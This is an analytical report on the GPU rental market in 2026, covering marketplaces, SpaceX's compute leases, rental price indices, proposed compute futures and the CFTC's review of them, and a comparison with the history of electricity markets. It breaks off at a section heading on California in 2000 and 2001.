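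Vast.ai is an online marketplace where owners list their machines at an hourly price. Renters search by chip and memory, pick an offer and can start work within minutes, paying for the time they use without a long contract. This is about as easy as renting a GPU gets, but the quantities are small. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* collects listings from Vast.ai and a rival, RunPod, once a day. In mid-November 2026, it listed 15 offers of one 96-gigabyte workstation chip, 14 of a lower-power version and 2 of a data-centre chip called the A800. An offer can cover several chips, and popular models probably have more offers, but nobody could assemble a large training cluster this way.

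Computable, a startup that runs weekly auctions, has a standing offer to buy GPU capacity back from its customers. Because customers know in advance how much they can recover, the offer gives an unusually clear measure of the bid-offer gap.

Ornn, besides publishing its index, runs a marketplace for longer reservations. Its founders described it in SiliconANGLE's *Ornn raises $33M to help companies buy and sell AI compute* (2026). A trade goes through these steps:

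1. Ornn gathers capacity from public clouds and neoclouds. Each operator signs a single supply contract that covers many tenants.
2. A buyer looks through the available clusters, sees the site, the hardware and the terms of each one, and reserves what it needs.
3. If the buyer's plans change, it can transfer the reservation or sublet it on a secondary market. Normally, in a transfer the newcomer takes over the contract, while in a sublet the first customer still owes the rent.

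SiliconANGLE gives no trading volumes or order sizes, and the founders were announcing a funding round, so the secondary market may still be small. Its design already matters for governance because it could affect who checks the identity of tenants. The founders say operators no longer have to vet tenants' finances one at a time, but an operator that stops doing so may also stop learning who its tenants are. Someone else, presumably Ornn, would then have to check. Ornn told Axios that it does not work with Chinese AI labs, so it must screen customers to some extent.

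Larger amounts of surplus capacity seem to go through brokers, who match the two sides privately and post no prices.

### AI developers that let out their clusters

Developers have sublet capacity both when chips were scarce and when they were plentiful. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting the pieces, presumably at a profit. By December, developers were subletting to limit losses. McKay cites a broker who said a well-known AI startup had begun reselling capacity, although its main business brings in tens of millions of dollars a month. Another broker expected AI companies to rent out their clusters between training runs. McKay gives no prices or contract lengths. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that startups are subletting quietly, so few terms are likely to become public.

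Regulators should pay particular attention to AI labs renting out clusters between training runs, because a cluster just used for training is already suitable for another run, unlike leftover hours scattered across many reservations.

The best-documented deals come from SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and rents out part of the data-centre capacity it built for them. SpaceX owns this capacity, so these are leases rather than sublets. According to its stock-market filing, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Google's lease costs $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. According to Verdict, if SpaceX had not delivered all the chips by 30 September, Google could, after a month's grace, cancel or accept fewer chips for a lower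 fee. Either side can end Google's lease on 90 days' notice from the end of 2026.

Constellation Research reports more than 222,000 Nvidia GPUs for Anthropic and 110,000 for Google. With 730 hours in a month, the hourly prices come to roughly:

- Anthropic: $1.25 billion ÷ (222,000 × 730) = $7.71
- Google: $920 million ÷ (110,000 × 730) = $11.46

Google's price is close to the $10 to $12 an hour that SpaceX charges for Blackwell chips. Anthropic probably pays less because its lease includes many older chips.

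The notice period makes these commitments much shorter than they look. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) values the deal at nearly $45 billion over the full term, but 90 days' rent is about $3.75 billion, or 8% of that. The parties have already changed the terms. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monthly fee was due to rise to $3.1 billion from December 2026, once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, and that the 90-day exit would apply after early 2027. Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the lease would not run past the middle of 2027. Musk replied that Anthropic would very probably want more capacity.

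SpaceX is advertising 50,000 H200s from a cluster whose lease Anthropic is reportedly not renewing, and SpaceX will choose the next tenant. This has much the same effect on the market as resale, since unwanted capacity goes to somebody else, but customer checks are quite different because the operator deals directly with each new user. A short notice period can therefore give customers some of the flexibility of resale without hiding who is using the chips.

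### How much capacity reaches an open market

Here, the open market means GPU capacity that any acceptable customer can rent at a posted or auctioned price, without negotiating a private contract. It includes on-demand and interruptible cloud machines as well as marketplaces. There is no published figure for its share of all AI chips, but multiplying three assumed numbers gives a rough estimate.

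| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that owners rent to outsiders | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Rented chips on terms under three months | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Short-term rentals open to any customer | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| **Share of all chips on an open market** | **0.75%** | **3.5%** | **12.6%** |

These inputs are guesses, though some evidence limits them. Most AI development happens on rented chips, according to Sastry and colleagues, but the hyperscalers also keep many chips for their own products. SemiAnalysis says that most rentals last at least six months and that short-term capacity is often what is left over. It also found in early 2026 that customers with on-demand machines refused to give them up, so capacity offered on demand was often unavailable.

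Parekh cites a June estimate by JPMorgan that chip makers shipped 10.1 million AI chips in 2025 and would ship 16.3 million in 2026. If these 26.4 million chips are taken as the total, the central estimate comes to about 920,000 chips. The total leaves out older chips and includes some not yet installed. The open market's share of computing power is probably lower than its share of chips, because large developers reserve much of the newest hardware.

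Resale by customers must be smaller still. If it made up a tenth of the open market, which is another guess, it would involve about 92,000 chips, or 0.35% of the total. That is far too few to weaken the largest owners' control. But it is 67 times the roughly 1,370 chips needed to complete a run of a million GPU-hours in a month, so even a tiny resale market matters for customer checks.

Long contracts dominate partly because lenders want them. The largest last four or five years and often cover 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or more. According to SemiAnalysis, neoclouds use them to borrow on good terms. In many cases a hyperscaler signs the contract with the neocloud and resells the capacity to an AI lab. These resales are very large, but outsiders can't bid for the capacity. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* adds that most banks still understand the compute market poorly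 and rely on a customer or guarantor with a strong credit rating. A neocloud that planned to sell by the hour would probably struggle to finance a large cluster. If hyperscalers become unable to guarantee more of these deals, lenders will have to accept more risk or stop lending. Much more capacity would reach the open market only if they accepted more risk.

### Common misreadings

Posted prices often differ from what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes put the median advertised H100 rate at $3.53, based on 36 listings from 34 providers. That was 29% above the $2.74 for completed rentals, although the two figures covered different dates and providers. According to SemiAnalysis, providers tend to leave on-demand prices unchanged for long periods, so when demand rises, the machines fill up first and the price jumps later. The composite index, which relies partly on prices quoted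 by clouds and marketplaces, fell by 1% between October 2025 and March 2026, while H100s sold out and contract prices rose by 38%.

Listings also exaggerate how much prices vary. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, found rates from $1.49 on Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's cloud. Data Center Knowledge reported a range of $0.72 to $15.14 for one chip across 24 marketplaces in May 2026. Each end of such a range can depend on a single listing, which may be out of date or include extra services. Some of the remaining variation reflects real differences in quality. The price range across the middle half of completed deals of the same length is a much better measure.

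Large price swings can reflect a shortage of listings rather than active trading. In one week in November, overfeed.news recorded a 99% rise in the cheapest listing for one version of the A100 and a 71% fall for the A10. These swings most likely occurred because there were very few listings. If the cheapest machine costs $0.27 and the next costs $0.53, a single customer renting the first one nearly doubles the lowest listed price. In a liquid market, one small order would hardly move the price.

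Finally, people tend to assume that a shortage or glut will last. According to the investor Tunguz, the premium for renting a B200 instead of an H200 fell to $0.28 an hour in November 2025 as new supply arrived, but later widened to $1.80. SemiAnalysis recalls that most observers in 2025 expected H100 rents to keep falling, shortly before they rose by more than a third. The current surplus could end just as quickly, or it could grow. JPMorgan expects shipments of 23.3 million chips in 2027, and new US rules that stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres may free up more capacity for others.

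Cheap GPUs and eager brokers in December 2026 are weak evidence that compute has become liquid. Stronger evidence would be contracts that routinely allow resale, a narrower range of prices for the same chip and contract length, and marketplaces that can fill an order for a few hundred linked chips during the next shortage.

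## Judging the price indices and the futures built on them

A cash-settled future protects a firm only if the index behind it tracks the firm's own GPU rental prices, and private deals make such an index hard to build. Three startups, Silicon Data, Ornn and Compute Desk, produce GPU rental indices that exchanges have picked for their futures. In mid-November 2026, 金融界 reported that no public exchange yet offered standard long-dated compute futures. US regulators had just postponed a decision on the first ones.

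### From rental deals to a daily price

An index publisher first defines a standard deal, such as one H100 rented on demand in the United States. It collects prices from clouds, marketplaces and brokers, and discards duplicates and obvious errors. It then adjusts each price for differences from the standard deal and averages the results. The table uses invented figures for four deals from one day.

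| Deal | GPU-hours | Reported price | Adjustment | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | $2.60 | None | $2.60 |
| B | 20,000 | $3.10 | −$0.30 for faster networking | $2.80 |
| C | 20,000 | $2.30 | +$0.40 for a one-year commitment | $2.70 |
| D | 10,000 | $2.90 | −$0.10 for location | $2.80 |

Weighting each deal by its GPU-hours gives an index of $2.68. A simple average gives about $2.73, and the median is $2.75. All three methods are defensible, but the 7-cent gap between the lowest and the highest changes the value of a 730-GPU-hour contract by $51.

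The adjustments are harder to defend, since each is an estimate. Customers who commit for a year pay less, so the publisher has added 40 cents to deal C. If the true discount that day was 60 cents, the index is 4 cents too low. Discounts like this change quickly. The gap between on-demand and one-year H100 rates narrowed from about $1.55 in spring 2024 to about $0.90 in October 2025, by SemiAnalysis' figures. On-demand machines had sold out by February 2026, so there was no going on-demand rate to compare with the one-year rate.

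The performance of rented Nvidia GPUs can vary by as much as 38% in real conditions, according to Silicon Data research cited by the AI news site Transformer. An H100 price index would count an hour on the slowest H100 the same as an hour on the fastest, unless the publisher tested the machines.

An index describes today's rents, but Silicon Data also sells a GPU Forward Curve of expected future costs, launched in April 2026 according to SiliconANGLE. Forward curves for oil are based largely on the prices of traded futures. Without listed compute futures, a GPU curve has to rely more on private contracts and modelling, so a lender should treat it as a forecast.

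### Where the publishers get their prices

CME Group's planned futures would settle on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indices. According to CME Group's product page, *Compute Futures*, both indices measure hourly on-demand rents at neoclouds and exclude the hyperscalers. Excluding them makes the prices in each index more alike, since Microsoft's listed H100 rate was nearly five times the cheapest rate on Vast.ai, but it also makes the indices a poor guide for anyone renting from Microsoft. The page gives no breakdown between advertised rates and rents that customers paid, which matters because advertised H100 rates were 29% above those for completed rentals in mid-October.

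Ornn's index has the advantage of using completed deals, but Ornn also runs a compute marketplace, so it has a commercial interest in the trades it measures. A cautious user would want to know how much of the index comes from Ornn's own customers.

Transformer reports that Compute Desk collects data on private rental deals from cloud companies. Compute Desk adjusts the prices for configuration and location, converts them to a common basis such as the hourly rate for a rental a year ahead, and also considers offer prices. Li and colleagues describe the index as compliant with the benchmark rules of the European Union and of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators. Such rules generally require a publisher to disclose its method and control conflicts of interest. These safeguards are useful, but a publisher can follow them and still have very few deals to average.

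Compute Desk's index uses prices from independent neoclouds and leaves out the one-off deals that the biggest AI companies negotiate. Brett Harrison runs Architect Financial Technologies, which plans to use the index for its own futures. He told Transformer that no futures market is perfect and that hedging some of the industry's volatility is still valuable. That is a fair argument for a neocloud renting out a few hundred chips, but a frontier developer with a five-year contract is in a market that the index doesn't cover.

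A user can test any index by asking the publisher to recalculate it without the largest contributor. In the example, dropping deal A raises the weighted index by 3%, from $2.68 to $2.76. The publisher could report this change every day, along with the number of deals, the GPU-hours behind them and the share of inputs that are advertised prices, without revealing anyone's contract.

### What the exchanges plan to sell

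| Exchange | Product | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CME | Monthly cash-settled futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indices | CFTC review extended into January 2027 at least |
| Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), owner of the New York Stock Exchange | GPU futures with Ornn | Announced in May 2026, not yet trading |
| Nodal Exchange | Cash-settled futures on Compute Desk's index, covering Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips | Announced in September 2026, not yet trading |
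| Architect | Futures on Compute Desk's index; also proposed futures with no end date | Has bought a US-regulated exchange, contracts not yet trading there |
| Kalshi, a prediction market | Contracts on compute prices | One product on offer since at least August; more planned |

Architect has changed partners. In January it planned to use Ornn's data for contracts on GPU rents and on memory chips (Hoodline, 2026), but in August Transformer named Compute Desk as its partner. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* reported in August that ICE and Architect both expected to launch later in 2026, without giving exact dates.

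Architect's January plan was for perpetual futures, which have no end date. Traders make regular payments to each other to keep the price of a perpetual close to the index. If the perpetual trades at $2.90 while the index is $2.80, buyers pay sellers, which discourages buying until the gap closes. If the perpetual is below the index, sellers pay buyers. Perpetuals suit a trader with a view on rents but no date in mind. A cloud company that wants to fix next year's income would find them less useful, because it can't know in advance how much it will pay or receive.

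On 29 May 2026 the CFTC allowed Kalshi to list perpetuals on Bitcoin and other digital commodities whose spot markets are "deep, active, and continuous", according to *The Market That Never Sleeps*, a note by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The GPU rental market would have trouble meeting that standard, because in March 2026 half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had no H100s or H200s to rent.

Prediction markets usually sell event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a specified event happens. For example, a contract might pay $1 if the H100 index ends the month below $2.50. An owner of H100s who bought a million of these contracts would receive $1 million whether the index ended at $2.49 or $1.50, even though the owner's losses would be far larger at $1.50. Event contracts are therefore a crude hedge, though their prices partly reflect what traders expect.

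*CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the long review of CME's contract when Kalshi already offered a similar product. Duffy's objection is fair if both products settle on equally thin prices. The CFTC could reasonably answer that three years of monthly futures would attract much larger positions, which would give traders more reason to tamper with the index.

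### Hedging a year of rent

Suppose a neocloud owns 1,000 H100s, rents them out by the hour, and fears that rents will fall. It sells 1,000 of CME's 730-hour contracts for each of the next 12 months, or 12,000 contracts in total, covering 8.76 million GPU-hours.

Over the year the index averages $0.50 less than the price at which the owner sold, while the owner's own rate falls by $0.60:

- Gain on the futures: 8.76 million × $0.50 = $4.38 million
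- Loss of rent: 8.76 million × $0.60 = $5.26 million
- Loss left over: $0.88 million

The hedge has covered five-sixths of the loss, and the rest is due to basis risk. If the owner knew that its rents usually fell by 60 cents for every 50 cents on the index, it could sell 14,400 contracts and cover the whole loss. But it would have to estimate that ratio from past data, and the indices have little history.

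Fees are a minor cost. CME Group planned to charge non-members $5.50 to trade a contract and $1.35 to settle it in cash. For 12,000 contracts, the fees total $82,200, or just under one cent per GPU-hour, before a broker's commission.

Idle machines are a much bigger problem. If the owner's rate starts at $2.80 and a fifth of its chips also go unrented, its revenue drops from $24.5 million to $15.4 million. The futures still pay only $4.38 million, which leaves $4.7 million of the loss uncovered. A contract on the price of compute doesn't cover lost customers, and in a glut the owner would probably face lower prices and lose customers at the same time.

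Hedging can also leave the owner short of cash, because exchanges collect losses on futures every day. If futures prices rose by $0.50 soon after the sale, the owner would have to pay $4.38 million within days, but its higher rents would arrive over the following year. An owner with heavy debts might have to close the hedge at a loss or sell something else to raise the money. Transformer warns that such forced sales could spread a fall in GPU rents to lenders and investors faster than it would spread without futures.

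H100 prices from the winter of 2025–26 show how far an index can diverge from the price a buyer wants to hedge. Between October and March, one-year rental rates rose by 65 cents per GPU-hour while SemiAnalysis' composite index fell by 4 cents. A developer renewing 1,000 H100s for a year at the March rate would have paid $5.7 million more than at the October rate. Hedging with futures bought at the index's October level would have lost it another $350,000 if the index had stayed at its March level. CME has chosen a different index, but it also tracks short-term rents and leaves out long contracts.

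### Would a compute future attract enough trading?

Exchanges launch many contracts that fail, and economists have studied why. Dennis Carlton's 1984 article *Futures markets*, which the CFTC cites, listed several conditions that favour a contract: uncertain prices, prices that move together across varieties of the good, many potential traders, a large value of trade, and prices free from control. Black (1986), in *Success and Failure of Futures Contracts*, added that a new contract competes with existing hedges and has to fit traders' risks well enough to make up for thinner trading. Brorsen and Fofana (2001), in *Success and Failure of Agricultural Futures Contracts*, compared farm products with and without futures and concluded that an active cash market was necessary for a futures contract to succeed.

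| Condition | Evidence for compute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain prices | One-year H100 rates rose 38% in five months | Strong |
| Large value of trade | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in private deals or owners' own use | Strong |
| No good existing hedge | A long reservation fixes the price, but the buyer must take the chips | Strong |
| Many potential traders | Many neoclouds and several trading firms, but few large buyers | Partial |
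| Prices free from control | No government sets rents, but Nvidia dominates chip supply | Partial |
| Related prices move together | Short-term and one-year H100 prices moved apart in early 2026 | Weak |
| Active cash market | Perhaps 3.5% of AI chips are on an open market | Weak |

Futures depend on price uncertainty because nobody pays to hedge a steady price. CME launched pork belly futures in 1961 and delisted them in 2011. By then, according to Transformer, people ate bacon all year and its price had become more predictable. Compute prices are still far from predictable, and some firms are very exposed to them. According to the investment site Augment, one AI startup with no product has committed more than $1 billion to compute, out of the roughly $2.6 billion it has raised.

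Hedgers also need speculators to trade with, because neoclouds would mostly want to sell futures and AI developers to buy them, but rarely in equal amounts on the same day. Jump Trading has set up a team to trade compute with its own money and plans to quote prices for CME's contracts, according to 金融界. DRW plans to use three trading teams. These firms should be able to get trading started, although the largest holders of compute may have little interest in taking part.

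Xing argues that Nvidia, with over 80% of the market for high-end AI chips, largely sets prices, as the oil cartel OPEC influences oil prices. This is a stronger objection to futures on the chips than to futures on their rent, because dozens of cloud providers set rents, and H100 rents jumped in early 2026 because of user demand. But Nvidia could still move rents by releasing a new chip early or directing scarce supply to favoured customers, and its staff would know about such a move before anybody else.

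*(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (Federico Bandi, 2026) provides the best available estimate of the value at stake. It calculates the gross value of the services provided in a year by the AI compute installed by the end of 2025. The CFTC quotes the result as about $430 billion to $1.3 trillion, or 1.4% to 4.0% of US GDP. The low figure seems plausible. A million H100s rented around the clock at October's price of $2.74 an hour would bring in $24 billion a year, so reaching $430 billion would take about 18 million of them, or fewer of the newer chips that rent for more. The high figure would take 54 million H100s, which is much harder to reconcile with the number of chips shipped.

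Bandi's figure measures the value of computing, including work that companies do on their own chips, so the amount actually paid for computing is much smaller. If only 3.5% of this value passed through an open market, the indices could draw on about $15 billion to $46 billion of rentals a year. That is enough for a useful futures market, but the range is only as reliable as the estimate of the open market's share. Harrison predicts a "multiple-trillion-dollar market", and Semafor reports that enthusiasts expect compute trading to rival the $6 trillion energy market. Such totals are possible because trading in futures can exceed the value of the underlying good many times over, but they would mean very large bets on a small number of rental deals.

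Bandi's paper also cites research on forwards for electricity, which traders can't store. It argues that the price of compute reflects both the cost of data centres and the value of AI applications, so futures could help "to aggregate and reveal information about the future of the AI economy". But a contract on hourly H100 rents at neoclouds would reveal only the outlook for one ageing chip in one part of the market.

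On this scoring, people have strong reasons to trade compute, but the market that has to supply the price is weak. A compute future could therefore become popular before its index is reliable, which regulators have good reason to worry about.

### How a seller could move an index

Suppose a trader adds a fifth deal to the four in the example, renting 20,000 GPU-hours at $3.60. The weighted index rises from $2.68 to $2.83. The trader has overpaid by $18,400, but if it also holds 5,000 futures contracts that settle on that day's index, it gains about $560,000 on them. If it owns the firm that supplied the GPU-hours, it also recovers the overpayment.

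The same deal raises the median by only 5 cents, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest price is. A position limit of 100 contracts would also help, because the trader would gain only about $11,200, less than the cost of moving the weighted index. The CFTC has asked how to estimate the deliverable supply of compute, which it would need to judge such limits.

Cloud companies have cheaper methods than overpaying. The CFTC, Transformer and 金融界 between them describe five:

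| Method | How it works | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an advertised rate | Costs nothing if no machines are free | The rate moves while the provider is sold out |
| Moving capacity | The provider lists cheap or expensive machines on venues the index covers | Volume on a venue jumps near settlement and then disappears |
| Timing deals | The provider completes or refuses deals while the publisher is collecting prices | Deals bunch in that period and prices soon reverse |
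| Trading with a related firm | Two firms with one owner make demand look stronger | The same owner is behind both accounts, or nobody uses the chips |
| Hiding a discount | The provider reports a high GPU price and cuts the price of storage | The customer's total bill is low for the reported GPU price |

David Wender, a former trader who is now a partner at the startup Symmetric Research, told Transformer about the hidden discount. A provider would have a reason to use it even without futures, because a high published rent supports the value of its chips and the loans it has raised against them. A provider that has sold futures gains when the index falls, so it has the opposite incentive. A regulator therefore needs to know each provider's futures positions and debts to tell which way the provider would want to push the price.

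Andrawes Bahou, the chief executive of Compute Desk, told the CFTC that somebody was likely to manipulate indices built on short-term rentals, because these markets are small and cheap to influence. Bahou sells a competing index, so the warning serves his interests, but the arithmetic supports it. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia who is not known to sell an index, warned about related firms trading with each other. He thinks compute futures could be useful in principle and that their value depends on how publishers build the index.

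None of these warning signs proves manipulation. Deals may bunch at the end of a month because contracts expire then, and a real shortage can raise the index sharply. Investigators would look for several signs together, such as an unusual deal near settlement, a large futures position at the same firm, and no matching change in rival indices. They would need invoices and ownership records to be sure. Kristin Johnson, a former CFTC commissioner, told Transformer that the agency has no authority to supervise the technology firms behind the prices. It can prosecute manipulation afterwards, but that does little to help a hedger whose contract has already settled.

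### The CFTC's review

A US futures exchange can list a contract by certifying that the contract complies with the law, or by asking the CFTC for approval. Either way, the contract must not be "readily susceptible to manipulation". For a cash-settled contract, the CFTC requires a settlement price that is reliable, acceptable, public and timely. The price must also come from a cash market that is liquid enough and hard to manipulate. Silicon Data publishes its indices daily, so they should meet the timeliness requirement, but they are much weaker on the liquidity of the market behind them.

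The CFTC published its request for comment on 21 August 2026, ten days after CME announced its contract terms. Besides its preliminary doubts about fungibility and standardisation, the agency questioned whether compute was liquid enough to support futures. It described compute markets as fragmented and opaque, and warned that dominant firms might be able to manipulate prices. Its most difficult question was whether to allow contracts that settle on data the agency may be unable to observe or verify. It also asked how many deals an index should need, what protections perpetuals would require, and whether compute raises unusual concerns about customer checks.

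The agency's chairman, Michael Selig, was nonetheless enthusiastic, saying in a statement carried by Markets Media that "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute." The White House's 2025 AI plan had already recommended improving the financial market for compute to help startups and academics obtain it. Cash-settled futures would help them only indirectly, by making costs more predictable or finance cheaper.

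By late October the CFTC had received more than 100 responses, according to Srinivasan (2026), in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*. Supporters made several arguments:

- Harrison told Transformer that neoclouds now have to act as their own insurers and financiers. A price that everybody could trade would help lenders value future rents, and so lower the cost of borrowing.
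- The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that, without a US market, price-setting might move to scattered or offshore venues.
- Ornn asked the CFTC to apply existing law flexibly while keeping its protections against manipulation, as Lai (2026), in *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*, reported.
- The Hyperliquid Policy Center wanted perpetuals as well, judged case by case, with standards for indices and market surveillance. Its position appears in Srinivasan (2026), in *Hyperliquid urges CFTC to expedite AI compute futures and perpetuals*.

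The argument about lending is the strongest, because banks already lend against GPUs and have few reliable prices to go by. The offshore argument also has some merit, since a foreign venue could use the same thin index with weaker safeguards. But moving the trading to Chicago or New York wouldn't make the index more reliable, and official approval would probably bring in much more money.

CME had planned to start trading on 5 October. On 21 September, the CFTC told CME that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended the review by 45 days, to 9 November (金融界, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*, 2026). Carmen Li, Silicon Data's chief executive, called the extra scrutiny normal for a new kind of market. A month later, Duffy hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, *CME on Track for Record Year*, 2026).

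The CFTC did not give its approval by 9 November. It had asked CME to accept another delay, and in a letter of 4 November CME agreed to 60 more days, until 8 January 2027. 金融界, relaying reports by the Financial Times and The Information, describes the 60 days as a minimum. The CFTC was worried about opaque rents and the power of a few suppliers, and planned more meetings with index publishers. A person familiar with the decision said that the agency wanted a sound market from the start and would not let Wall Street rush it.

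CME agreed on the condition that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract during the extra 60 days, whether by certification or with approval. This would stop a rival from gaining a head start while CME waits, which matters because traders tend to gather wherever a contract first becomes liquid. But doubts about Silicon Data's index would then also delay contracts on Ornn's and Compute Desk's indices, even if one of those turned out to be better.

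The CFTC has also asked whether an exchange should have to share information with every venue and cloud company whose prices feed its index. Such a requirement would give the exchange, and through it the CFTC, regular records of physical rental deals. To catch related firms trading with each other, the records would have to name the owners of both parties. Regulators could then learn more about who rents GPUs, even if the futures never deliver any GPU time. The records would not show what anybody ran on the chips or include resales outside the index.

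## Comparing compute with electricity

Supporters of compute futures often point to electricity, which is also hard to store and has a large futures market. One way to test the comparison is to list the conditions that had to be in place before electricity traded easily, use the failed attempts to see which conditions mattered, and check whether compute meets each one.

### Why power was hard to trade

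A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that a one-megawatt load uses in an hour. It has to be generated at almost the moment of use, and the lines that carry it have limited capacity. A MWh in Philadelphia at 6 p.m. is therefore a different good from one there at 3 a.m. or one in Ohio at 6 p.m.

Electricity prices were very volatile as a result. The US Energy Information Administration's *Derivatives and Risk Management in Energy Industries* (2002) puts the annual volatility of spot prices in the years up to 2001 at 305% to 436% for power at four large trading points, 78% for natural gas and 24% for soybeans. In June 1998, hot weather and plant failures briefly pushed the price of Midwestern power from an average of $25 per MWh to more than $7,500. By comparison, H100 rents on one-year contracts rose 38% in five months during the shortage of early 2026.

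The structure of the industry was another obstacle. Most Americans bought power from a local utility that owned the plants and the lines and had an exclusive right to serve the area. State regulators set its prices to cover its costs plus a fair return. Utilities built their lines mainly for their own customers, with little spare capacity for moving power between regions. An independent power plant could reach buyers only over a competitor's lines.

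### Opening the lines and running the grid

Congress opened wholesale power to competition in 1992, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued the main rule four years later. FERC's *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities* (1996), known as Order 888, required utilities with interstate lines to publish their terms for carrying power and offer them to rivals without discrimination. In return, utilities could recover the cost of past investments that competition made unprofitable. A companion rule, Order 889, required them to post prices and available capacity on a shared online system, so that rivals could see whether a line had room.

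Open access alone did not create a liquid market. By 1999, FERC had concluded that utilities could still favour their own plants, and it pressed them to hand control of their transmission lines to independent regional operators.

Physics also made a central operator necessary. Electricity spreads over every available path, so a sale from one utility to another loads the lines of neighbours who have no part in the deal. Hogan (2019) points out in *Strengths and Weaknesses of the PJM Market Model* that nobody can calculate the spare capacity on a line without knowing what every generator and customer on the grid is doing. PJM, named after Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, began as a pool of utilities in 1927 and in 1997 became the first fully functioning independent system operator that FERC approved.

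PJM now runs two linked auctions. In the day-ahead auction, which began in 2000, generators offer power and buyers bid for each hour of the next day. PJM works out the cheapest plan that the lines can carry and sets prices from it. The real-time auction then settles any differences from that plan. For example, a factory might buy 100 MWh a day ahead at $40 per MWh, then use 110. It would pay $4,000 for the first 100 and the real-time price for the other 10. If that price was $90 per MWh, its total bill would be $4,900.

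Traders with no plants or customers can also bid in the day-ahead auction and close out their positions in the real-time market. They profit if the two prices differ, and their bids push the prices closer together. According to Hogan, the average gap was 6 cents per MWh in both 2017 and 2018, though in opposite directions.

### Why two places need two prices

Suppose a 500 MW power line connects two places, West and East. West uses 200 MW and East uses 800 MW. West has 800 MW of plants that cost $20 per MWh to run and another 400 MW that cost $30. East's plants cost $60.

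With a bigger line, West's plants would supply all 1,000 MW, and everybody would pay $30, the cost of the last plant running. With the actual line, West can generate only 700 MW, and East has to generate the other 300 MW itself. One more MWh would cost $20 in West and $60 in East, so these are the two prices. In one hour:

- Customers pay 200 × $20 + 800 × $60 = $52,000
- Generators receive 700 × $20 + 300 × $60 = $32,000
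- The operator has $20,000 left over, which is the $40 price gap on the 500 MW crossing the line

PJM uses this surplus to pay the holders of financial transmission rights. A generator in West that has promised 100 MW to a customer in East owes the operator $4,000 an hour to send that power across the line. If it also holds rights to 100 MW, it gets the $4,000 back. It can therefore sign a long contract with a distant customer without taking on the risk of congestion charges.

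PJM's first market, in April 1997, had a single price for the whole region, calculated as if transmission lines had unlimited capacity. In the example, that price would be $30, so the owners of West's 100 MW of idle plants, which cost $20 to run, would want to start them even though the line was full. Something like this happened on the first hot day, when owners of idle plants sold directly to customers at less than the single price. PJM had to honour the deals until they endangered the grid. In April 1998 it switched to a separate price for each location, and it now updates more than 12,000 of these prices every five minutes.

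Electricity prices can differ widely from place to place. Hogan (2025) cites a moment in March 2008 when power cost $131.21 at a hub in Minnesota and −$1.57 at the First Energy hub, so sellers there were paying customers to take it. Next 10's *Curtail to Compute* (2026) reports gaps of more than $200 between places in California less than 200 miles apart.

A single H100 price has the same weakness if it averages over regions or networks that buyers can't substitute for one another. Providers whose machines are worth more than the average will sell privately, and those who remain will tend to have worse machines.

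### Futures that failed and futures that lasted

The New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) started the first US electricity futures on 29 March 1996, according to *Is there a future for electricity futures?* The electricity was to be delivered at the California–Oregon border or at Palo Verde in Arizona. Each contract covered 736 MWh over a month, delivered at 2 MW for 16 peak hours a day, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CFTC Approves NYMEX Futures Contracts* (1996).

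In 1998 a trade association predicted more than a trillion dollars of trading in power futures. Instead, trading in the NYMEX contracts nearly stopped during 2000, and the exchange delisted them in February 2002. Until then it kept publishing closing prices, so anyone who used them to value a contract was relying on prices that didn't come from actual trades.

EIA mainly blames the physical market. Regulation differed between states and kept changing, congestion weakened the link between the price at a trading point and prices nearby, and only about 10 trading hubs had liquid spot markets with easily visible prices. The collapse of Enron, a leading power trader, in late 2001 made traders more worried about default, but it can't be the main reason because these futures had already lost their trading volume by then.

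The design that lasted settled in cash on PJM's prices. Mondo Visione's *Nymex Announces Launch Plans For Monthly, Weekly, And Daily PJM Electricity Futures* (2003) dates the monthly contract to 11 April 2003. Trading in the monthly contract reached 7,110 contracts on 25 January 2005, nearly double the previous record, according to NYMEX's *Exchange Sets Record for Clearing Off-Exchange Transactions* (2005). NYMEX added 11 more power contracts the next month, several for hubs in the Midwest.

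| | 1996 contracts | 2003 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | Delivery of power over a month | Cash |
| Physical market | Mostly private deals | Auctions run by PJM |
| Public price | Patchy | Calculated by PJM for every hour |
| Result | Delisted in 2002 | Record trading by 2005 |

Cash settlement probably helped, because a trading firm could take part without arranging to receive power. The exchange's guarantee of payment probably helped too, and it mattered more after Enron collapsed. But the largest difference seems to be that PJM calculates the price from the offers and bids it uses to run the grid, so a futures trader doesn't have to trust a survey. The planned compute futures would also settle in cash, but no operator produces a price for them to settle on.

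### California in 2000 and 2001

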